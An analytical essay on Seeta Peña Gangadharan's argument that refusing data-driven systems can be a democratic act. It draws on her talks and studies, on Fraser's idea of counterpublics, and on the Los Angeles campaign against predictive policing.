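# Seeta Peña Gangadharan's Politics of Refusal toward Data Systems and Automated Technologies

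## From promoting internet access to criticising data systems

Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a media and communications scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE), argues for a politics of refusal: people harmed by data-driven systems have a right to refuse them, and refusing can be a democratic act. Such systems collect data about people and use them to sort, predict or decide, with or without a human making the final decision. Examples include credit scoring and software that allocates housing to homeless people. Refusing a system means rejecting or resisting the terms on which a company or government offers or imposes it. Gangadharan makes this case mainly in a 2019 TEDxLondon talk and in the chapter *Digital Exclusion*, part of the 2021 collection *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*.

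Gangadharan started from a position close to the opposite of refusal. For years she campaigned for digital inclusion, the policy aim of giving everyone internet access, devices and the skills to use them. The lack of these things is usually called digital exclusion, and policymakers treat it as a problem to solve. The abstract of *Digital Exclusion*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, links the term to long-running debates over internet infrastructure, uptake and marginalisation that came to include privacy and surveillance only later. Gangadharan also applies the term to people who deliberately exclude themselves from data-driven systems. According to her LSE profile, she studies such people and counts their self-exclusion as a form of refusal.

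### Getting everyone online

In her TEDxLondon talk, *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*, Gangadharan recalls feeling excited and empowered when she first connected to the internet in 1992, in her college dormitory's computer room. She came to think of the internet as something everyone deserved, like air or water. In 2011 she was promoting universal broadband at a think tank in Washington, DC.

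The federal government was then spending heavily on the same goal. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, the stimulus law passed after the financial crisis, provided $7.2 billion for broadband. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, $4.7 billion of this went to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which set up the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program (BTOP). Only about a tenth of that money paid for teaching people to use the internet or giving them somewhere to use it. Speed Matters, in *BTOP is Working To Expand Broadband Adoption*, counted 44 projects to encourage adoption, worth over $250 million, and 66 for public computer centres, worth over $200 million. Gangadharan celebrated the programme at the time, and it helped to fund her research.

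One of her early objections was to how officials measured success. NTIA asked applicants to show a lasting increase in broadband subscriptions. In *Defining and Measuring Meaningful Broadband Adoption*, Gangadharan and Byrum (2012) argued that counting home subscriptions misses much of what matters. They wanted researchers to also look at the libraries and neighbourhood organisations where people learn to use the internet, and communities to help define what counts as adoption. For instance, some critics of the funding dismissed teenagers' use of social media as a waste, but Gangadharan and Byrum pointed out that it could meet a need for company and build useful skills. Their criticism was still about how to do digital inclusion well.

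A more basic doubt had begun in 2011, when an instructor at an organisation that taught computer skills to low-income adults told Gangadharan about a student who had never been online. As a fun exercise, the instructor had the student type her name into a search engine. The first result was an arrest record from years earlier. In the talk, Gangadharan stresses that the search engine had defined this woman before she had a chance to define herself. An arrest is not a conviction, she adds, and US police disproportionately target people of colour, so a search result like this can carry an existing bias into a new setting.

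Gangadharan found a larger example in the financial crisis itself. In a post on an LSE blog from about the time of the talk, she describes how digital technology helped to sell subprime mortgages, high-cost loans to people with weak credit, whose defaults fed the crisis. Online marketers set up innocent-looking websites where visitors could work out what loan they might qualify for. Lenders mined demographic data and used data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to find areas to target, most of them Latino or African American. Lenders harmed these borrowers by seeking them out and selling them a bad product, rather than by overlooking them. Gangadharan sees a cruel irony in the fact that the crisis led to the broadband programme she had celebrated, when it had already hinted at the surveillance and targeting that the programme's new users would face. She claims only that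 these methods helped create demand for the loans, and does not estimate how much subprime lending depended on them.

By 2012 she was writing about the two subjects together. In *Digital inclusion and data profiling*, Gangadharan (2012) argued that online surveillance affects everyone with broadband, but that poor people, communities of colour, indigenous people and migrants are potentially more vulnerable to its harms. The remedies she proposed were still modest. According to the Benton Institute's summary of *Joining the Surveillance Society?*, she wanted inclusion programmes to improve their teachers' knowledge of privacy, and developers to make privacy tools easier to use.

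### A study of first-time users

In *The downside of digital inclusion*, Gangadharan (2017) studied these worries in the classroom. Over eighteen months in 2012 and 2013, she worked with four organisations in large north-eastern US cities: a computer training centre, a senior centre, a social movement organisation and a public library system. All four mainly served low-income communities of colour. She observed 17 classes, with 40 adult students and 5 teachers, and talked with more than 100 staff members, some of whom worked with her on three teaching tools about privacy. She also reviewed digitalliteracy.gov, the government's online library of teaching materials, and found that in March 2013, 11 of its 477 resources dealt with privacy and none with surveillance or data profiling.

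The students mostly wanted to use the internet to find work and information, but they arrived expecting someone to watch them. They worried more about government than about companies, which Gangadharan traces to their experience of the welfare system. At the training centre, so few students were willing to email the mayor or another official that the instructors made the exercise optional. One instructor said students were afraid of getting "on a list".

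Going online also exposed them to new trouble. One library user, under pressure to produce a résumé, entered his job history and contact details into a "free" service that demanded payment on the last page. He had no money, so he left without a résumé, and the company had his data. Another person followed a link in an email about job searches, entered a date of birth, address and phone number, and then received incessant calls about a distance-learning course. The study also contains what seems to be the arrest-record case, though in this version the instructor runs the search and the record is twenty years old. The result, which Gangadharan describes as "neither false nor duplicitous", unsettled the student because it showed her that she did not manage her own reputation.

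Few students had any way to protect themselves. Most struggled with basics such as typing an address into a browser, and they clicked past privacy policies even when instructors told them to read carefully. Some used the internet less, asked a child or grandchild to go online for them, or stayed offline altogether. One man balked at opening a Gmail account when Google asked for his phone number. But most of those who expressed anxiety felt resigned and helpless.

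Gangadharan did not design the study to show systematic effects, and much of its evidence comes from staff members' recollections. It therefore does not show how common these harms were, or whether the students would have been better off offline. It does document that classes which taught people to look for work online also led them to open real-name accounts and gave them little opportunity to ask who was collecting their details.

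Gangadharan did not conclude that these users should stay offline, because they "had no choice but to depend upon broadband". By 2012, 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies accepted job applications only online. At this stage she was still a reformer, and she looked to regulators for help, above all the Federal Communications Commission, which she thought could make privacy a core part of its inclusion programmes.

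### Technologies of control

In the 2019 talk, Gangadharan used the broader term "technologies of control" for data-driven systems through which companies and institutions limit people's choices. She gave three reasons why the internet of 2019 threatened more control than the one she encountered in 1992. It had become a huge industry, in which Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Alphabet together took in more than $800 billion in a year. Computers could find patterns in far more data and predict what people would do or buy. Devices now connected people whether they knew it or not.

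Gangadharan argues that data systems can create a cycle of hardship. An institution collects data about a person, often someone who has already had to hand over a great deal to get welfare or housing. It builds a profile from the data and uses it to grant or deny a job, a loan or a home. A denial leaves the person worse off, and the new hardship can enter the record that the next institution consults. Credit scores are perhaps the clearest case. As The Nation explained in *How Companies Turn Your Facebook Activity Into a Credit Score*, a low score means higher interest, which makes monthly payments harder to meet, and missed payments lower the score again. Gangadharan's own example in the blog post is the Coordinated Entry System in Los Angeles, which determines whether a homeless person gets housing and can leave an applicant with no clear reason for a denial. She argues that people with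 little support find it hardest to recover from such a decision.

Accurate data can drive this circle as well as faulty data, and the 2017 article gives examples of both. E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether someone may work in the United States, routinely misidentified people with non-Caucasian-sounding names as ineligible. Subprime lenders correctly identified people with poor credit and targeted them with risky loans. Better data would help workers whom E-Verify wrongly rejects, but it would not help these borrowers and might well make it easier for lenders to target them.

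It is harder to say how much of the damage comes from the technology itself. In the talk, Gangadharan says that data-driven technologies "entrap us", and she draws on nearly 140 interviews by Our Data Bodies, a research and organising collective she co-founded. Interviews can show how people experience such a cycle, but they cannot easily separate the effects of a database from those of the policing, low wages or welfare rules behind it. Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) are more cautious in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, where they argue that technology assists an unjust society, exists alongside its other techniques of discrimination, and does not belong at the centre of the explanation.

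Gangadharan later criticised corporate power more strongly. In *Technological Refusal When Our Bodies Are at Stake*, a Responsible Data post written after late 2020, she describes "sovereign" technologies. She argues that companies get people hooked on services that constantly collect data and adjust to it, and then act with impunity, which makes them the sovereign power over daily habits. The Covid-19 pandemic sped this up, because governments had to put public services online at short notice and came to depend on the same suppliers. Her starkest example is the iris scanning of refugees. In 2020 the UN refugee agency reported using it widely in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Zambia and Malawi. Gangadharan objects that such systems make people trade privacy and dignity for basic needs.

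"Sovereign" is too strong if taken literally, and the post contains a counterexample. The online grocer Ocado planned a delivery depot directly behind her children's primary school in Britain. Residents protested, the local council revoked the planning licence, and a court upheld the decision, although Ocado was preparing to appeal when she wrote the post. A refugee who needs food aid has much less bargaining power than those residents.

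### Repair or refusal

Many people who accept some version of this diagnosis want to repair the systems. In the talk, Gangadharan lists the usual proposals: more data, fairer algorithms, more diverse technologists and more responsible companies. In the blog post, she also considers breaking up network monopolies. She finds all of these insufficient, mainly because such solutions, she writes, "concentrate power and choice in tech elites and political elites". Engineers decide what counts as a fair algorithm and regulators decide which company to break up, but the people whom the systems track have no say. The same objection would presumably apply to a more diverse team of engineers, since they would still be choosing for everyone else.

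That objection would stand even if the repairs worked, but Gangadharan and Niklas doubt that technical repairs alone would work. What counts as fair depends on what one thinks equality requires, and they complain that researchers on fair machine learning seldom state their view. A fairer algorithm also does not stop police officers or employers from discriminating against the same people without a computer.

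Reformers can reasonably reply that many people cannot leave a system, and that a better system may be the only improvement available to them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Gangadharan's own research. She and Niklas interviewed 30 representatives of European civil society organisations in 2017 and 2018, and a number of them wanted existing systems fixed. One explained that in Poland, a migrant mother whose child has no national identity number cannot use the online form for kindergarten enrolment. She needs a form that accepts her child, and refusing to use it would only complete their exclusion. Another interviewee reported that people of African descent and Muslims were pushing for more data collection, because without figures officials could ignore their situation. Anti-poverty groups wanted automated welfare offices to follow fair procedures and keep a human involved.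 The American students who had to go online to find work were in a similar position.

Her treatment of political elites is also open to question. Voters choose legislators, and breaking up a monopoly could give people more services to choose from and the option to leave one of them. The Ocado dispute fits both accounts, since the residents refused the depot but needed a council and a court to enforce their refusal.

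Gangadharan still supports efforts to repair data systems. In the Responsible Data post she writes that efforts to make data work more just, including a toolkit on racial equity to which two of her Our Data Bodies colleagues contributed, "will remain important and necessary", and she calls for countering the power of companies "on top of this". In the talk she says she still believes in universal access. *Data Refusal From Below* brings refusal closer to repair by treating it as an act of design, on the grounds that people who refuse a system are working to reshape it. She still differs from reformers, who can be satisfied once a system treats people fairly, because she thinks people should be able to refuse even a fair system.

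## What refusal means and why it is called democratic

If people should be able to refuse even a fair system, harm cannot be the only reason to refuse one. Gangadharan finds another reason in democratic theory. In the 2021 chapter, she argues that people who reject the terms of a data-driven system may be taking part in politics, even though they appear to be dropping out. Policymakers tend to see them as digitally excluded and in need of help. Gangadharan thinks this is sometimes a mistake, because the term "digital exclusion" covers several different situations.

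### Kinds of digital exclusion

Gangadharan listed these situations at the book's launch in early 2021, which a New York research institute hosted online and published as Data & Society's *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*. Five of them are bad for the people concerned:

- They have no internet access, or no company offers broadband where they live.
- They lack the skills to use the internet.
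- Companies track and target them.
- Surveillance pushes them further to the margins.
- The wealth of the big technology companies, and its concentration in certain places, shuts them out.

New cables and computer classes can remedy a lack of access or skills, but not tracking or surveillance. Gangadharan calls tracking a form of exclusion, seemingly because a profile can deprive someone of a job or a home, and so exclude them from much more than the internet. The term is a little odd, since tracking mostly happens to people who are already online. It is also not obvious that the wealth of technology companies excludes people in the same sense as a missing connection does.

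In the abstract of her University of Cambridge talk, Gangadharan calls these problems together a "plausible structural story", a phrase she borrows from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. The story attributes the disadvantage of marginalised communities to the conditions in which people choose whether to use technology, rather than to anyone's poor choices. Gangadharan accepts this story but worries that it hides what people do about their situation.

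She therefore adds a kind of exclusion that people choose by refusing a system. She calls it "generative" because it can lead people to reimagine what technology does in their lives and what it should do. The same word appears in *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), a study of older Korean immigrants. They avoided digital services that felt emotionally or practically risky, and relied on information that people they trusted had checked. They also built alternatives to the platforms they refused.

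### The argument step by step

Gangadharan does not present her case as a formal argument, but it can be set out roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments set the terms of data-driven systems, which often make life harder for people who are already marginalised.
2. Some of these people refuse, reject or resist those terms, alone or together, and so exclude themselves.
3. Excluding themselves can lead them to reimagine the systems and demand better ones.
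4. When they do this together, they can gain communicative power, roughly the ability to organise and be heard, and turn it into political power.
5. People who gain a say over the systems that govern their lives are taking part in democracy.

Conclusion: digital exclusion is not always a loss of democratic participation, and refusal can be a democratic act.

The claims about self-exclusion, reimagining and collective power are in the chapter's abstract, and the opening premise is the diagnosis that Gangadharan defends elsewhere. The conclusion also depends on a link between gaining a say and democracy, which she does not spell out in the abstract or at the launch. As it stands, that link is too simple, because a bank that lobbies its regulator also gains a say over the rules that govern it, and few people would call that a victory for democracy. The link is much more plausible for people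 who start with less than an equal say, which is presumably why Gangadharan builds the argument around marginalised groups.

The step from excluding oneself to demanding something better is the most doubtful. Some of the adults in Gangadharan's 2017 study of computer classes stayed offline, and most of those who voiced anxiety felt resigned and helpless. They had excluded themselves in a sense, but nothing in the study suggests that they then reimagined the internet. So some self-exclusion is just the loss that policymakers take it to be. This does not refute the argument, because its conclusion is only that refusal *can* be democratic, which a few good cases would establish. In the chapter, Gangadharan looks for such cases among community organisers and residents in Detroit.

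### Communicative justice and counterpublics

Gangadharan bases her argument on a framework she calls communicative justice, which concerns how marginalised groups gain communicative and political power and how technology helps or hinders them. She disputes the assumption, common in arguments for digital inclusion, that people must get online and learn the skills before they can participate meaningfully in a democracy. On her account, a group may gain more power by staying out of a system together than by joining it on someone else's terms.

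At the launch, she traced this idea to the philosopher Nancy Fraser. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, Fraser (1990) criticised the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of the public sphere, the space in which citizens discuss matters of common concern. Habermas described an ideal of one such space, open to all, where people set aside differences of wealth and rank and talk as if they were equals. Historians had shown that in practice it excluded women and propertyless men. Fraser added that inequality persists after formal barriers are removed. In faculty meetings, for example, men interrupt women more than the reverse, and they take longer turns. If there is only one public sphere, subordinate groups have nowhere to work out what they need except under the supervision of the people who dominate them.

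Such groups have therefore repeatedly set up spaces of their own, which Fraser named subaltern counterpublics ("subaltern" means subordinate). Her main example is the American feminist movement of the late twentieth century, with its journals, bookstores, conferences and research centres. Women in these spaces came up with terms such as "sexism" and "sexual harassment", then used them to press their case in the wider public. Fraser insisted that a counterpublic is both a place of "withdrawal and regroupment" and a base for agitation directed at everyone else. Because of this outward aim, she thought the idea worked against separatism in the long run.

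Fraser thus gives Gangadharan a good precedent for claiming that withdrawal can serve democracy, but the precedent supports some refusals much better than others. Neighbours who meet to discuss police cameras and then campaign against them fit Fraser's description, but a man who deletes his Facebook account without talking to anyone about it does not. Gangadharan wants to see individual refusals as political too, but in the chapter's abstract she credits *collective* self-exclusion with transforming power.

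Leaving a database also differs from leaving a discussion. Feminists who held their own meetings gained a place to speak, but someone who keeps their name out of a database has to find one elsewhere. Fraser's point about supervision may connect the two. If a group organises on a platform that records its members' messages and contacts, outsiders can watch it regroup, so refusing the platform might protect the space the group needs. The group's cause may still be undemocratic, since Fraser warned that some counterpublics are openly anti-democratic.

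### A disagreement about the public sphere

In their chapter in the same volume, the philosopher Joshua Cohen and the political scientist Archon Fung seem to treat the public sphere more as something to repair. At the Data & Society launch, Fung described how they judge whether a public sphere is good for democracy. People should have certain rights and opportunities: free expression, equal chances to express themselves, access to reliable information, a diversity of views, and communicative power, by which he meant being able to find like-minded people and organise with them. They should also care about the truth and the common good, and treat one another with civility, which requires listening to opponents and explaining oneself to them.

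Cohen and Fung applied the standard to the mass media of the mid-twentieth century and to today's social media. They found that mass media were better at seeking truth and keeping discussion civil, while social media let in a wider range of views, including those of people without money or connections. Fung wanted governments, companies and citizens to rebuild the digital public sphere. *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere* (Cohen and Fung, 2023) puts particular weight on citizens, who would need a deeper sense of responsibility for how discussion goes.

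Gangadharan told the same audience that she starts from a different understanding. She said that the public sphere has had systemic exclusions ever since people first conceived of it, and that theories about the flow of information rarely include marginalised groups. This is close to Fraser's view, but it is only a limited objection to Cohen and Fung. They ask for equal chances of expression, and a public sphere that shuts out poor or black citizens would fall well short of that. They could agree with Gangadharan about the history and still think the remedy is to let everyone in.

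Her better objection is to what the yardstick measures. Gangadharan said that the power of platform companies "isn't only about speech", because it is tied up with a new kind of economic power. A city could have truthful newspapers and polite, diverse debate online while its housing office ranked homeless people with software that nobody could question. Cohen and Fung might answer that residents would use a healthy public sphere to expose such software and get it changed. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that officials listen. In a review, the political theorist Rahel Süß made a related criticism of the whole volume, arguing that it neglects the power involved in owning, designing and controlling technology. Süß did not discuss Gangadharan's chapter, which is less open to this complaint than most of the others.

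Refusal may also seem uncivil. Fung said that citizens owe each other explanations and cannot simply "show people the hand", which is more or less what someone does by refusing to fill in a form. But Cohen and Fung's norm covers citizens in debate, and it is hard to see why a tenant would owe a landlord's screening company the same courtesy. Fung (2005) had raised this difficulty long before in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, where he observed that many claims about the duty to deliberate apply under highly favourable conditions, and asked what people should do when force prevails over argument. He was responding to an essay by Young in which an activist declines to deliberate with powerful people who never have to account for their actions. That essay seems closer to Gangadharan's position than the phrase she borrowed from Young.

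### What refusal is for

Refusal means rejecting uses of technology that others present as inevitable. In the abstract of the University of Cambridge talk, Gangadharan denies that it means opposing technology or rejecting devices and the internet wholesale. Scholars in neighbouring fields keep having to make the same clarification. Karppi, in *For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling*, quotes the researcher Adi Kuntsman's complaint that readers think such work is "calling people to live in the woods". A speaker in *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31* (2025) explained that refusal means not just answering yes or no to an option but also asking why there are no others and what authority the people offering it have.

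At the launch, Gangadharan said that confronting data collection helped her interviewees survive, feel dignified, set the record straight and have a sense of control, and that some agitated directly against the institutions responsible. In the Cambridge abstract, she states a larger aim, which is for marginalised people to decide together what kind of technological world they want to belong to.

These aims do not always go together. To survive, a mother may have to answer a welfare office's questions even when she finds them degrading. Setting the record straight also fits awkwardly with self-exclusion. In the TEDxLondon talk, Gangadharan gives examples of people who go to "staggering lengths" to correct data about themselves, and of others who feed "noise" into systems to confuse them. Both groups count as refusing under her definition because they reject the terms on which an institution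 describes them, but it is a stretch to call them excluded when they are still in the database.

Gangadharan applies the concept more broadly in *Technological refusal* (2021), the abstract of a University of Washington talk. She considers protests inside the technology industry, such as walkouts by Google employees over Project Maven, the company's contract with the Pentagon. She also counts "public interest technology" and ethical frameworks for developers as implicit forms of rejection. If writing an ethics framework is refusal, refusal is hard to distinguish from ordinary reform. Gangadharan seems aware of this problem, since she planned to question what these cases have in common with resistance by marginalised people. At the launch she worried that technology companies were co-opting the idea with offers of "participatory AI".

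### What kind of right

Near the end of the 2019 talk, Gangadharan predicted that exercising "our right of refusal" will define active digital citizenship. She cited no law that grants this right and named no one who has a duty to respect it. At the launch two years later, she was less certain and asked, "do we actually have the right to refuse it?"

A right to refuse could mean that people do nothing wrong by refusing and that nobody may force them to take part. Many people already have such a right. For example, nobody forces a homeless person in Los Angeles to apply for housing through the Coordinated Entry System. But this freedom is worth very little if people who stay out of the system also give up the chance of a home. A more demanding right would require the housing agency to consider them in some other way and not hold the refusal against them. Gangadharan must have something like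 this in mind, because she says that refusal is about choice, "so we can lead lives we value".

What a right to refuse would require of institutions depends on the case. An employer or welfare office could be required to give people another way to apply. A search engine or data broker would have to do something else, such as remove information, because it often holds data on people who never dealt with it. The woman whose arrest record came up in her first search had never been online before, so she had been offered nothing to refuse. People would also have to know that a system was judging them, and have a regulator or court to turn to if an institution ignored their refusal. Without these conditions, the right would be mostly a moral demand, though a short talk may not be able to offer more than that. The right is at least consistent with Gangadharan's continuing belief in universal access,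 just as a right to vote is consistent with a right to abstain.

It is less clear whether the right belongs to individuals or to communities. One person's refusal does little to stop police from scanning faces in the street. At the launch, Gangadharan welcomed the resistance to facial recognition and predictive policing (using data to forecast crime and direct police) emerging from American cities. A city-wide ban can protect residents who could never refuse on their own, but it also overrules any who want the technology. This conflict is plausible, since Gangadharan and Niklas heard in their interviews that some minority groups in Europe wanted officials to collect more data about them. Collective self-determination would let the community decide, but some individuals would then lose the choice that Gangadharan promised them in the talk.

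### Civil disobedience

Gangadharan also asks her TEDxLondon audience what form of "civil disobedience" they will practise against machines and the institutions behind them. The philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change the law or government policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007), this is the most widely accepted account, and under it people who commit civil disobedience also accept the legal consequences to show their fidelity to the rule of law.

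Few of the examples in the talk meet this definition. Leaving social media is normally lawful, and people who correct a false record may well be using a procedure that the law provides. Sharing resources with neighbours breaks no law. Feeding false data into a system comes closer, since it could be illegal in some settings, such as an application for benefits. But it works best when nobody notices, and civil disobedience has to be public.

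Gangadharan could reply that there is often no law to break. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* makes this point about Black Lives Matter activists, who cannot directly disobey police brutality. Similarly, no law requires people to have a low credit score, so they cannot protest their scores by disobeying one. Rawls allowed for such cases, because protesters may break a different law from the one they object to. For instance, opponents of facial recognition could block the road outside a police station and be civilly disobedient in the full sense. But they would still have to break some law, and most of the people Gangadharan describes do not.

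At the launch she spoke more tentatively of "a new form of civil disobedience", and asked whether refusal might be almost a civic duty. Such a duty would be hard to defend for people who need the services they would be refusing. The looser use of "civil disobedience" is less of a problem, and it partly fits, because people who refuse a system may suffer for it. But the penalty is usually a lost job or benefit rather than a fine or a prison sentence, and they may suffer it without anyone noticing that they have protested. "Non-cooperation" would describe most of her examples better, and no premise of her democratic argument requires anyone to break the law.

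## How people refuse in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles

Gangadharan's claim that people refuse data-driven systems rests mainly on interviews by her collective, Our Data Bodies. Interviews are good evidence that some people refuse, and of why they do, but not of how common refusal is. They are also weak evidence of whether refusal works, since someone may feel more in control even though nothing has changed at the welfare office. Campaigns are better evidence of whether refusal works, because it is possible to check whether a police department dropped a programme.

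### The Our Data Bodies study

Between 2015 and 2020, the collective worked with local organisations on participatory research in Charlotte (North Carolina), Detroit and Los Angeles. According to LSE's *Our Data Bodies*, the team studied how data systems affect low-income adults who need housing or public assistance, or who are coming out of prison. The plan also included a nationally representative survey, which could show how common an experience is, but in her talk Gangadharan relies on the interviews. Part of the funding came from the Digital Trust Foundation, which Facebook set up after a class action lawsuit.

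In *Reclaiming our data*, Petty, Saba and colleagues (2018) reported nearly 135 in-depth interviews with people in the three cities' "most historically marginalized neighborhoods". By the 2019 talk, the figure was nearly 140. The team does not say in the talk or in the abstract of the 2018 report how it found these people or what it asked them. Because the collective worked through community groups, it may have reached more people already angry about surveillance than a random sample would have.

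In the talk, Gangadharan says that the interviewees' "primary response is refusal". The report's abstract is more mixed. Petty and colleagues list "resignation and resistance" together as one of the patterns they found, along with insecurity, targeting, and the separation of families through prison, deportation or foster care. Their interviewees wanted privacy, but they also wanted to be "seen and heard as whole human beings". Staying out of databases might protect their privacy without helping them to be seen and heard.

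Gangadharan quotes one resident of each city at some length:

- **Charlotte:** Jill pleaded guilty to writing worthless cheques in 2003. Almost 15 years later, employers still held it against her, and she had found only temporary and contract work.
- **Detroit:** Bebop had been through a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a utility shutoff. Records of all three were "out there for everybody to see" while Bebop was trying to provide for children and grandchildren.
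- **Los Angeles:** Mika described the annual review in public housing, at which tenants practically have to apply again and prove that they are still poor. "It's actually made to keep you right where you are."

These stories show what data systems do to people, not how people refuse them. Mika describes the review as something tenants must go through to stay. Sam, another Detroiter, comes closest to defiance, saying "I don't think I've surrendered", but does not explain in the passage Gangadharan quotes what not surrendering involved. Gangadharan names people when she describes harm but lists the practices of refusal without saying who did what, which makes the practices harder to assess.

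### Five kinds of refusal

The acts of refusal Gangadharan lists can be sorted into five kinds. People correct data that misrepresent them, feed misleading data into systems, leave social media, turn to one another for help, and organise. In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias say it can be hard to see such different strategies as parts of the same repertoire. The strategies also differ greatly in what they can achieve.

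Correcting data helps only if the data are wrong. Jill's guilty plea was real, so she would need employers to disregard it or a law that stopped them from asking about it. Supplying misleading data may confuse a system that guesses people's interests from their behaviour, such as one that builds advertising profiles, but it would do little about Bebop's foreclosure, which is on record. People who leave social media can escape some targeting and abuse there, but a housing office still has the data it already held about them.

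Turning to other people works differently because it reduces the need for the system. Someone who can borrow from a neighbour does not have to pass a credit check, though people in poor neighbourhoods often have little to lend. Gangadharan describes interviewees restoring human relationships and finding ways to redistribute resources. Of the responses she lists, this perhaps best fits the idea that refusal is generative.

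Organising is the only one of the five that aims to change a system for everyone it affects. Gangadharan admits in her LSE blog post that turning daily, individual acts of refusal into something organised "will take great effort". To help with this, the collective produced a manual, *Digital defense playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018), which offers communities tools for "reclaiming data". According to Allied Media Projects, a media organisation in Detroit, the manual contains workshop guidelines, tip sheets and stories, and draws on gatherings and workshops as well as the interviews. In one exercise, people map their "data self".

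Mariella Saba, a member of the collective, developed the manual's central idea, "Power Not Paranoia", in Los Angeles through conversations with local groups. One was the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). People first talk about how the police, welfare offices and hospitals profile them, in a way meant to relieve some of the strain, and then use those conversations to build collective strength. This is a practical version of the step in Gangadharan's argument from excluding oneself to demanding something better, though a manual cannot show how often people take that step.

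### Older immigrants and queer artists

Two studies by other researchers found similar behaviour among quite different people. For *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement*, researchers recruited 29 older immigrants in late 2024 through a Buddhist temple and a senior day-care centre in the New York area, and a Korean-speaking social worker interviewed them. A faulty app deleted seven recordings, leaving 22 interviews of roughly an hour or less, 20 of them with women. The questions covered how comfortable people were with technology, what they thought of AI tools, what made new technology hard to learn and who helped them with it.

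These interviewees relied on a few familiar apps, especially KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service that let them call relatives abroad for free. One woman had stopped using apps after a mishap in a group chat. Another avoided digital tools because she worried about security.

The researchers argue that such behaviour is often refusal, and that others mistake it for a lack of skill. This is convincing for the woman who worried about security, but the other woman may just have found the group chat embarrassing. The researchers also had the concept of refusal in mind when they developed their themes, which made them more likely to find it, but they asked three people from the community to review their early findings, which is some protection against reading too much into the interviews. Still, the interviewees had not left the data economy, since KakaoTalk and YouTube were central to their digital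 lives.

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports more explicit refusal among 15 queer artists in the United States, interviewed between March and May 2024. They discussed generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT and Midjourney that produce text or images on request. Eight of the artists never used it. One of them said this was deliberate, because companies had built the models from people's work without their consent. Another artist felt guilty for having used ChatGPT once to explain a technical concept.

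Their methods overlap with those in Gangadharan's list. One artist had stopped posting art online and now shared it only "person to person". Fan fiction writers placed notices above their stories asking AI developers not to copy the stories automatically as training data. Some artists also tried to detect and call out people who used AI without admitting it. This made artists in general feel they had to prove that their own work was real.

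One interviewee did not think refusing AI was the main issue and wanted artists to concentrate on workers' rights, including rules on how employers use the technology. That is closer to the reformers' position than to Gangadharan's, although one would expect refusal to be popular in the interviewee's group.

The study also illustrates why interviews cannot show how common refusal is. The researchers advertised on Reddit and Twitter for people with "positive or negative" attitudes to AI, but mostly critics replied. Nine of the 15 disliked or strongly disliked generative AI, and only two liked it. Taylor and colleagues then looked more closely at the source of this scepticism, and they do not claim that their interviewees are representative of queer artists. Interviews with artists also cannot establish whether a notice above a story affects what an AI company does.

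### The campaign against predictive policing in Los Angeles

Gangadharan's best example of organised refusal is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's campaign against two police programmes. Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began in 2011. It singled out places connected with gun and gang violence and people whom the police considered "chronic offenders". According to Courthouse News, it used technology from the data company Palantir, which builds profiles from government and private databases. The other programme, PredPol, was software that used past crime reports to forecast which city blocks were most likely to see crime.

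Nobody can opt out of a crime forecast for their own street, so the quieter forms of refusal were of little use in Los Angeles. In the blog post, Gangadharan describes how the Coalition instead began researching and organising when the news media started to report on high-tech policing. By 2016, its members were turning up every week to shut down meetings of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department. They filed public records requests to find out what the programmes did, and sued the city when it denied them. With academics and other local groups, they questioned the reliability of the research behind PredPol and raised possible conflicts of interest.

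MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reports that in May 2018 the Coalition published a critical report on predictive policing and took its concerns to the department's inspector general. The Coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and police commanders also spoke at a meeting on data-driven policing. Advocates crowded a hearing in August 2018 to demand a review, according to Courthouse News, and the commission ordered one on August 14, according to the Office of the Inspector General. That same month, before the review was finished, Police Chief Michel Moore suspended the part of LASER that dealt with chronic offenders.

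According to MyNewsLA, the inspector general's March 2019 audit found that the data programmes lacked oversight and that officers had used inconsistent criteria to decide who was a chronic offender. The inspector general could not determine whether PredPol was effective. In April, Moore permanently cancelled the chronic offender programme. He and other leaders then ended LASER, a day after a meeting on the subject.

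The Coalition seems to deserve much of the credit for the end of LASER. Its members and allies demanded an audit, the commissioners agreed to one, and the chief acted on the results. But the police did not adopt the Coalition's reasons. According to Courthouse News, the Coalition argued that the tools relied on data from racial profiling and made communities unsafe. Government Technology's *LAPD Pulls Plug on Another Data-Driven Crime Program* gives the reason for ending LASER as inconsistent data, which a department could fix with better training and clearer rules. So the programme ended without the police accepting that they should not run such programmes at all.

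The Coalition's role in ending the use of PredPol is harder to establish. In 2019 Gangadharan credited the Coalition with helping to put the software on pause, but the police were evidently still using it the following spring. In a memo of April 15, 2020, quoted by BuzzFeed News, the department announced that it would "immediately discontinue the use of PredPol" and blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. Moore cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan, a campaign coordinator with the Coalition, rejected this explanation and said "this was clearly the community rising up".

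Each side had an interest in its own version, since a police chief would rather not be seen giving in to protesters and campaigners need victories to keep people involved. The pandemic explains the timing well, but a department that has to save money must still choose what to cut. After the audit, which the campaign had helped bring about, Moore could not point to good evidence that PredPol reduced crime. The campaign therefore probably made PredPol easier to cut, even if the police would have kept it with a larger budget.

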